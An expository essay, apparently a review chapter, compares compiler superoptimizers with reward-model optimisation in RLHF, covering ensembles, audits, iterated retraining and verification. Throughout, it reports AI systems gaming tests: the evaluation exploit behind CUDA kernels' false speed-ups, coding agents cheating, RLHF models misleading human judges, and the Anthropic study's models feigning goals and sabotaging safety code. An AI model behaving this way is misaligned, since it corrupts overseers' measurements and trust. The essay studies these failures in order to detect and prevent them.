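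In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it mostly stacked the decoy in place of the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements before training. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the arrangement they flagged and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

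The check was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It needed labels for only 120 to 512 attempts per study, while a single training run used 5,040. In further, smaller drawer experiments, the margin by which wrong-drawer failures scored above average correlated at 0.80 with their later growth. The reward model's accuracy at telling these failures from successes correlated with that growth at only 0.10.

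This worked partly because the failure was already common. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 14% of the starting policy's total, so 512 labels included about 70 of them. If only one attempt in 1,000 had failed this way, 512 labels would have had just a 40% chance of including an example. The formula also describes only changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, so it can't predict new behaviour that training creates.

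When the check detects a divergence, the developer has to change the reward, because weaker optimisation only slows the divergence's growth. Luo and colleagues did this without labels. In the simulator, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original position, then scored the final images again, so a robot could no longer earn reward by moving the wrong drawer. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 percentage points instead of 10.9, while successes rose by 14.1.

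### Disagreement among reward models

Some warning signs need no new labels at all. A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons, which together form an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two ways of using this during optimisation. One takes the lowest score from any member. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

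R(y) = average of the members' scores − λ · variance of their scores.

Each ensemble had five reward models. A larger gold model supplied the comparisons, and the team deliberately reversed a quarter of them to imitate human inconsistency. Neither method over-optimised with best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, but averaging the five scores did. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation but also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

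Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random starting points, then trained five reward models from each. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary answers. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks that used preference comparisons.

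Reward models that shared their pretraining were much more forgiving of each other's choices. They gave the selected answers higher scores than models with different pretraining did. A simple formula shows why this matters. Write the score of member i as

r_i = T + B + E_i,

where T is the true reward, B an error that all members share and E_i an error of its own. The disagreement between members reveals only the size of the E_i. Averaging k independent members divides the variance of that part by k but leaves B unchanged. If every member overrates long answers by two points, they will agree perfectly about those answers and all be wrong.

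The preference comparisons used to train a reward model don't determine how it should score answers unlike those in the data. Ensemble members that share pretraining start with the same representation of text, so they tend to score such answers in the same way. Different pretraining makes their errors more independent. On summaries of Reddit posts, an automatic judge preferred the best-of-n choices to the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble that didn't.

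Members of even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against one such ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case the ensemble members rewarded the same change, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Members tend to disagree when familiar answers are close in quality, but they can agree and still be wrong about answers far from the training data.

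Combining reward models built on different companies' language models does not guarantee an improvement. Wang and colleagues trained a policy using the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen-based reward model and one from a Llama-based one. Judges preferred its answers to those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained with the Qwen-based reward model alone. The answers of the policy trained with both reward models also became longer. Both reward models were trained on the same comparisons, which may have given them some of the same faults.

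### Reading the policy's hidden states

A reward model normally receives only the text of an answer. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give it the policy's hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes the text. They found that these states are more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, particularly in the later layers of the network. Their method, R2M, adds a small component that combines the hidden states with the reward model's representation of the answer.

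R2M updates this component and the final scoring layer throughout training, without new labels. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, and R2M treats the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the training loss spreads the scores further apart, because answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike during training.

On held-out preference data, the original reward model was right 72.3% of the time. Adding the hidden states without training the new component lowered accuracy to 68.3% or 69.2%, depending on the policy. Training the component raised accuracy to 77.4% and 78.6%. The win rate of a policy based on Llama 3 also rose, from 30.2% to 38.2% on a standard chat benchmark. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave a win rate of only 26.4%, so the hidden states appear to carry useful information.

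None of this warns the developer when the reward model diverges from the true objective. R2M changes the reward as the policy changes, but it learns from the reward model's own preferences. If the reward model scores a persuasive wrong answer above a plain correct one, the update can strengthen that mistake. The improvement on held-out preferences shows that such mistakes did not dominate in these tests, but measuring it required true labels. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to providing a warning. It trains a detector to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal states, then reduces their reward.

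### Retraining on fresh labels

After finding a problem, the obvious repair for a developer is to label some of the optimised policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, as tensor compilers do when they refit a cost model to new timings. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between the answers in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model, much smaller than the gold model, on these choices, and then trained the policy against it.

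The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant the team used.

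Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. By the fourth round, this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit probably came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. They had the same amount of data as the first, so their improvement must have come from the source of the answers.

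Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had become less varied, so further training had less to select from.

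The averages also did not show all of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic sensitive to differences in their tails. In every round, the distributions moved apart again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even when the average scores stayed close.

### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

Instead of waiting for the next round, a developer can feed audits into training as it runs. Wang and colleagues did this with a Qwen policy and a Qwen-based reward model. They audited each answer with probability p. An answer that escaped the audit received its proxy score z_p. An audited one received its gold score z_g minus a fine:

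z_g − F · max(0, z_p − z_g − τ).

The fine applies only when the proxy overrates an answer by more than a tolerance τ, which they set so that 90% of the starting policy's answers were within it. They varied p and F but kept p × F equal to 1, so the expected fine for a given answer stayed the same. If only the expected punishment matters, as in a simple economic model of crime, all these combinations should work equally well.

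The table shows how often judges preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's. The number of audits follows from the roughly 307,000 answers in each training run.

| Answers audited | Fine F | Approximate number of audits | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |
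| 5% at random | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% |
| All | 0 | 307,000 | 75.7% |

Frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of that gain came between auditing 2% and 5% of answers, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a percentage point.

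A likely reason is that rare fines make the training signal very noisy. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point more than the tolerance, the fine averages one point at any audit rate p, but its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 7 points at p = 0.02 and 2 points at p = 0.2. With the rarest audits, a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates. The fines seem to account for most of the gain, since auditing 5% of answers raised the win rate by 4.3 points with a fine and only 1.4 points without one. More frequent audits also put more gold scores into training, which could have helped on its own.

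The severe fines did reduce the share of the gain in proxy score that had no counterpart in the gold score, from 41% without audits to 20% with 2% of answers audited. But the audits mostly reduced unjustified reward, and judges saw hardly any improvement in the answers. A developer who tracked only this percentage would have thought the audits were a great success.

The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen-based reward model scored it above the Llama-based one by more than a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues set this threshold to flag 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the flagged share rose to 8.2%. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than random checks. Targeting gave the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but it used more audits than random checks of 5% of answers, and the difference in win rate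 could be due to chance.

A policy can also learn to stay just under a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues tested for this by looking for an excess of answers just below the threshold, as economists do to find taxpayers who report incomes just under a limit. They found 3.7% more answers there than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only weak evidence that the policy learned to stay under the threshold.

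All of these schemes relied on a gold model that could score answers with little compute. The 2% scheme used about 6,100 audits in a single run, and the 5% scheme used 15,400, so a developer with a few hundred human judgements could not run either directly.

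## Which compiler safeguards carry over to a trained policy

Superoptimizers optimise crude proxies very hard and do little harm. AlphaDev-S judged speed by length alone, yet its designers ran little risk of choosing a short but very slow routine, because they timed the correct programs before picking one. One might conclude that heavy optimisation against a reward model is just as harmless if someone checks the result at the end. This argument by analogy rests on three premises about compilers:

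1. The final measurement is the true objective, so a program that only looks good on the proxy fails it.
2. The program that engineers measure is the program that people use.
3. If a candidate fails, the engineers discard it and keep the original program, so they lose only the time spent searching.

### What a timing measures

AlphaDev's timing protocol shows how much work a good final measurement takes. Mankowitz and colleagues took the fifth percentile of 1,000 readings, each covering 10,000 random inputs, and used 100 machines for the final comparison with the human version. For VarSort3, AlphaDev's routine was about 4% faster than the human one, and the 95% confidence interval was only about 0.4% wide.

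The fifth percentile describes a routine's speed when little slows it down. Mankowitz and colleagues treat cache misses (delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory) as noise. But a large application causes many of its own cache misses, and its users have to wait for them.

When the team rewrote its sorting routines in C++ for LLVM's standard library, sequences of five items sorted up to 70% faster, but sequences of more than 250,000 items sorted only about 1.7% faster. For five items, the team used a 43-instruction program instead of its shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++ code.

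A routine's ranking can also change with context. Ullrich and Hack, at Saarland University, timed about 5,600 routines for sorting three values, first alone and then as the last step of two longer sorting algorithms, quicksort and mergesort. The table gives the ranks of four of these routines, where 1 is the fastest.

| Routine | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 1,494 | 1,129 | 2,113 |
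| Handwritten, without branches | 3,861 | 1,090 | 2,394 |
| Handwritten, with branches | 5,618 | 4,833 | 5,212 |
| Mimicry | 5,569 | 845 | 4,202 |

Mimicry's routine, which uses instructions that rearrange several values at once, changes rank the most between tests. But Ullrich and Hack picked the best version of each routine separately for each test, and Mimicry's entry for the quicksort test has different instruction counts from its entries for the other two. Its jump to 845th place is therefore partly due to different code. The other three routines in the table have the same instruction counts in every test.

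Timed alone, the routine with branches took 27.7 ms, about 2.5 times as long as the slowest kernel that Ullrich and Hack's search found. Inside quicksort, it was faster than more than 750 of those kernels. A superoptimizer that timed its surviving candidates only in isolation could therefore pick the wrong program for quicksort, even with perfect measurements. The loss would usually be modest, since quicksort with AlphaDev's kernel took only 4% longer than with the best one.

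### Exploiting the timing test

Errors can be much larger when the search can affect the measurement. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve CUDA kernels, which are routines that run on Nvidia graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

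The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had got around the correctness check. Sakana AI admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had allowed the system to avoid the check in a number of cases.

Later that year, the company's researchers measured the problem by running a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for such kernels (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks, but only 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with exploitable faults. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.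 In a simple average over 200 tasks, one false 100-fold speed-up adds about 0.5, so a few can badly distort the result.

Several of the faults were in the tasks. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them, some had outputs that varied too little between tests, and some compared the new kernel with needlessly slow code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) also found that KernelBench had graded an incorrect kernel as correct, and that its random tests did not cover different input shapes or memory layouts. In *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab list further problems, including submissions that contained a new kernel but never ran it. They also added guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible.

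Later systems had similar problems. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), coding agents several times reported implausibly large speed-ups without having improved the kernel. One exploit reused stored results from an earlier run, which passed the correctness checks but would be useless in practice. Shetty and Jain (2025) found a growing number of exploits on GSO, a benchmark that asks models to speed up code. They stress that the tasks were realistic and could be solved honestly, unlike tests that use contradictory instructions to elicit exploits.

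STOKE avoids this problem because it can only edit short sequences of machine instructions, which it runs in a sandbox, and because it uses real timings only once, to rank the surviving candidates. A language-model agent can write almost any code, sometimes with the evaluation code in view, and it often receives a timing after every attempt. The timing test then guides the search, so it becomes another proxy whose faults the search can exploit. AlphaDev also learned from real timings, but its simple instructions for moving and comparing values gave it little opportunity to interfere with the measurements.

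The natural fix is to add a test that the search never uses. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting states and times each kernel in several ways. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reserves a set of realistic tasks for evaluation and gives the agent access only to other tasks, so researchers can see when an apparent gain is false. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people set and enforce the evaluation rules but do not review or edit the kernels. These measures restore the first premise as long as developers neither use the final test in the search nor bring it in indirectly by revising the system until it passes.

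### People as the final measurement

Human judgement is considered the final measurement for a reward model, but an answer can influence the person who judges it. The experiments of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, are the best-known evidence that RLHF can exploit this. Judges made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong because its code was clearer.

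*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, has since cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Their review of the code found that the reading experiments withheld most of the relevant text. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but training cut them to 482. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

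Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study.

The critics attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompting must account for some of the difference. On the programming problems, training cut off about a third of the prompts, though they say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

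Wen's team replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage simulates judges who have no time to read it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because people often judge answers they cannot check. When neither the policy nor the reward model can tell which answer is right, sounding convincing is the main thing left to reward. But the reading results apply to that situation, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be with a well-informed reward model. Both sides agree that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

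More recent experiments test whether model-written arguments can sway people at all. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments for and against an answer shifted people's ratings of how plausible it was. The researchers used GPT-4o because annotators had judged its arguments the most convincing among several models. Choosing a model this way selects for human approval, but far more weakly than training does.

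*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned language models true or false positions and had them try to persuade people. After accounting for other features of the conversation, flattery was associated with 1.83 times the odds of success, and misleading statements with 1.58 times. In another analysis, only flattery predicted success. These associations do not prove that flattery persuaded people, but they suggest what a policy might learn if its reward depended on persuasion. Judges, whether people or language models, agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category, which would make such statements hard to penalise reliably.

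Human judgement is a better final measurement when there are several independent judges with more time and access to the facts. A developer can also hold back some judges from training, as kernel researchers hold back tests. But new judges with the same weaknesses may approve the same misleading answers, whereas timing the code on a new machine with a working clock would usually expose a false speed-up.

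### One program against a policy

A superoptimizer returns one program for a given task. STOKE, the superoptimizer from Schkufza and colleagues, proves that this program is equivalent to the original on every input, within the limits of its validator, so a user can run it on inputs that nobody tested.

Once trained, a policy is also a single program, with prompts as inputs and answers as outputs. But nobody can specify the right answer to every prompt, so there is no general statement of correctness to prove. Auditing a few hundred answers can estimate the policy's average quality on similar prompts, but users also depend on its answers to new prompts, which nobody has checked.

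Some optimised code, like a trained policy, is tested on only some of the inputs it may receive. Mankowitz and colleagues tested AlphaDev's VarInt routine during training on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Lange and colleagues criticise the original KernelBench for testing each kernel on only one input configuration. A kernel could be correct and fast for that configuration but fail on others, so its measured speed would be weak evidence of its value in a real application. Engineers can at least list the input shapes an application will use and test each one, whereas the prompts people will write are much harder to list.

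Best-of-n with a check on each chosen answer is a closer parallel to a superoptimizer. For each prompt, the system would:

1. Draw n answers from the starting policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Have a reliable judge assess the few with the highest scores, together with one ordinary answer.
3. Return whichever answer the judge rates highest.

This adds the final measurement that ordinary best-of-n leaves out. The user receives the exact text that the human judge approved, and the ordinary answer is the fallback, like the original program in a superoptimizer. If the reward model overrates every answer it selects, the system returns the ordinary answer, and the only loss is some computation and the judge's time. The judge can still make mistakes, but an error in the reward model reaches the user only if the judge misses it.

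Reinforcement learning drops the check on each answer before use. It changes the policy's answers to every prompt, including prompts that neither the reward model nor any judge has seen. Checking a sample of the new policy's answers still leaves the rest unchecked before use.

The main obstacle to checking every output is the time it takes. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call the sorting routines trillions of times a day, so even a very long measurement adds almost nothing when spread over every use. People usually read an answer from a language model only once. If a service answered a million prompts a day and each check took five minutes, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, a full day's work for more than 10,000 people. Checking individual answers makes sense when many people will reuse the answer, when the stakes are high, or when a program can do the checking.

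### Going back to the original

A superoptimizer can test thousands of bad programs without harm. STOKE runs its candidates in a sandbox that blocks access to forbidden memory, and the original program remains available throughout. Someone must still compare the fastest rewrite with the original. STOKE times only the rewrites with the lowest estimated costs, so if the estimates are wrong, even the fastest of these rewrites could be slower than the original, as Souper's version of Clang was.

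Developers can similarly save checkpoints of a policy and return to an earlier one, as Wolf and colleagues did between rounds of RLHF. But restoring old parameters does not undo actions the newer policy has taken, or remove its answers from data used to train other models. Developers also have no reason to go back until someone notices a fault.

Automatic detectors may not help with that. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect faulty programs. On a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when triggered, the method ranked faulty programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time. On Wen's own RLHF-trained programming model, it did little better than chance. A detector that finds a planted fault may miss one that arises unintentionally during training.

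Compiler rewrites are also easier to remove individually than a policy's learned behaviors. If one of the 40 rewrites that the Souper team added to Microsoft's compiler proved harmful, engineers could remove it and keep the other 39. A policy uses the same parameters for many kinds of task, so returning to an old checkpoint discards useful improvements along with the fault. Further training might remove only the fault, but it may just stop the fault from appearing in the situations that developers test.

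### Reward hacking that spread

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence that a fault learned on one kind of task can affect others. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their tests were vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

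The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although the training had not rewarded this. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about giving a false impression of those goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

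Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who audited only conversations would have thought the problem was fixed. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable also reduced misconduct elsewhere by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

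There are good reasons not to treat these figures as estimates for ordinary training. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where they would work, and some of the evaluations were artificial. They also thought that normal safety evaluations would easily catch the resulting models. The success of changing the instructions also shows that cheating need not spread, because much depends on what the model learns about the meaning of the cheating. Still, while a timing exploit in one sorting routine does not make a compiler's other programs less reliable, the experiment gives a concrete reason to check a trained policy outside the tasks where a fault began.

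### Answers that a program can check

A strong reply to these objections is that a program can verify the answers to many useful tasks. It can compare a mathematical result with a known value, run a formal proof through a proof checker, or run code against tests. The true measurement then takes little enough computation to use on every answer. The system can discard answers that fail, try again, and fall back on existing code if nothing passes. This restores much of the compiler case, including the match between the answer the system checks and the one the user receives.

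There is some evidence that rewarding correctness directly helps. When Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

How far the reply goes depends on how often the check accepts wrong answers. Suppose that each attempt by a policy is correct with probability c, and that the tests wrongly accept a fraction m of the incorrect attempts. If the system returns the first attempt that passes, and correct attempts always pass, the returned answer is correct with probability

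c / ( c + (1 − c)·m ).

With m = 0.02, the tests reject 98% of wrong programs. If half of the policy's attempts are correct, the returned program is correct 98% of the time. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in 100 is correct, this drops to 34%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Training against the tests can also raise m, because it rewards wrong programs that pass as much as correct ones.

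A proof checker comes closest to STOKE's validator because it can make m extremely small. But it checks only the statement that someone wrote down, which may leave out something the user wanted. Ordinary software tests usually leave out more, and an agent may be able to interfere with them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI. Using tests that the agent cannot see or change reduces this risk, and so does running the tests on a separate machine.

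Even a perfect check applies only to the property it measures. Code can give the right results and still be hard to maintain, and a correct medical fact can appear in advice that is unsuitable for the patient. A policy trained on mathematics and programming will also receive requests for advice, summaries and judgements that no program can verify. The developer can still check each proof and piece of code the policy writes, but has to rely on audits and human judgement for the rest.
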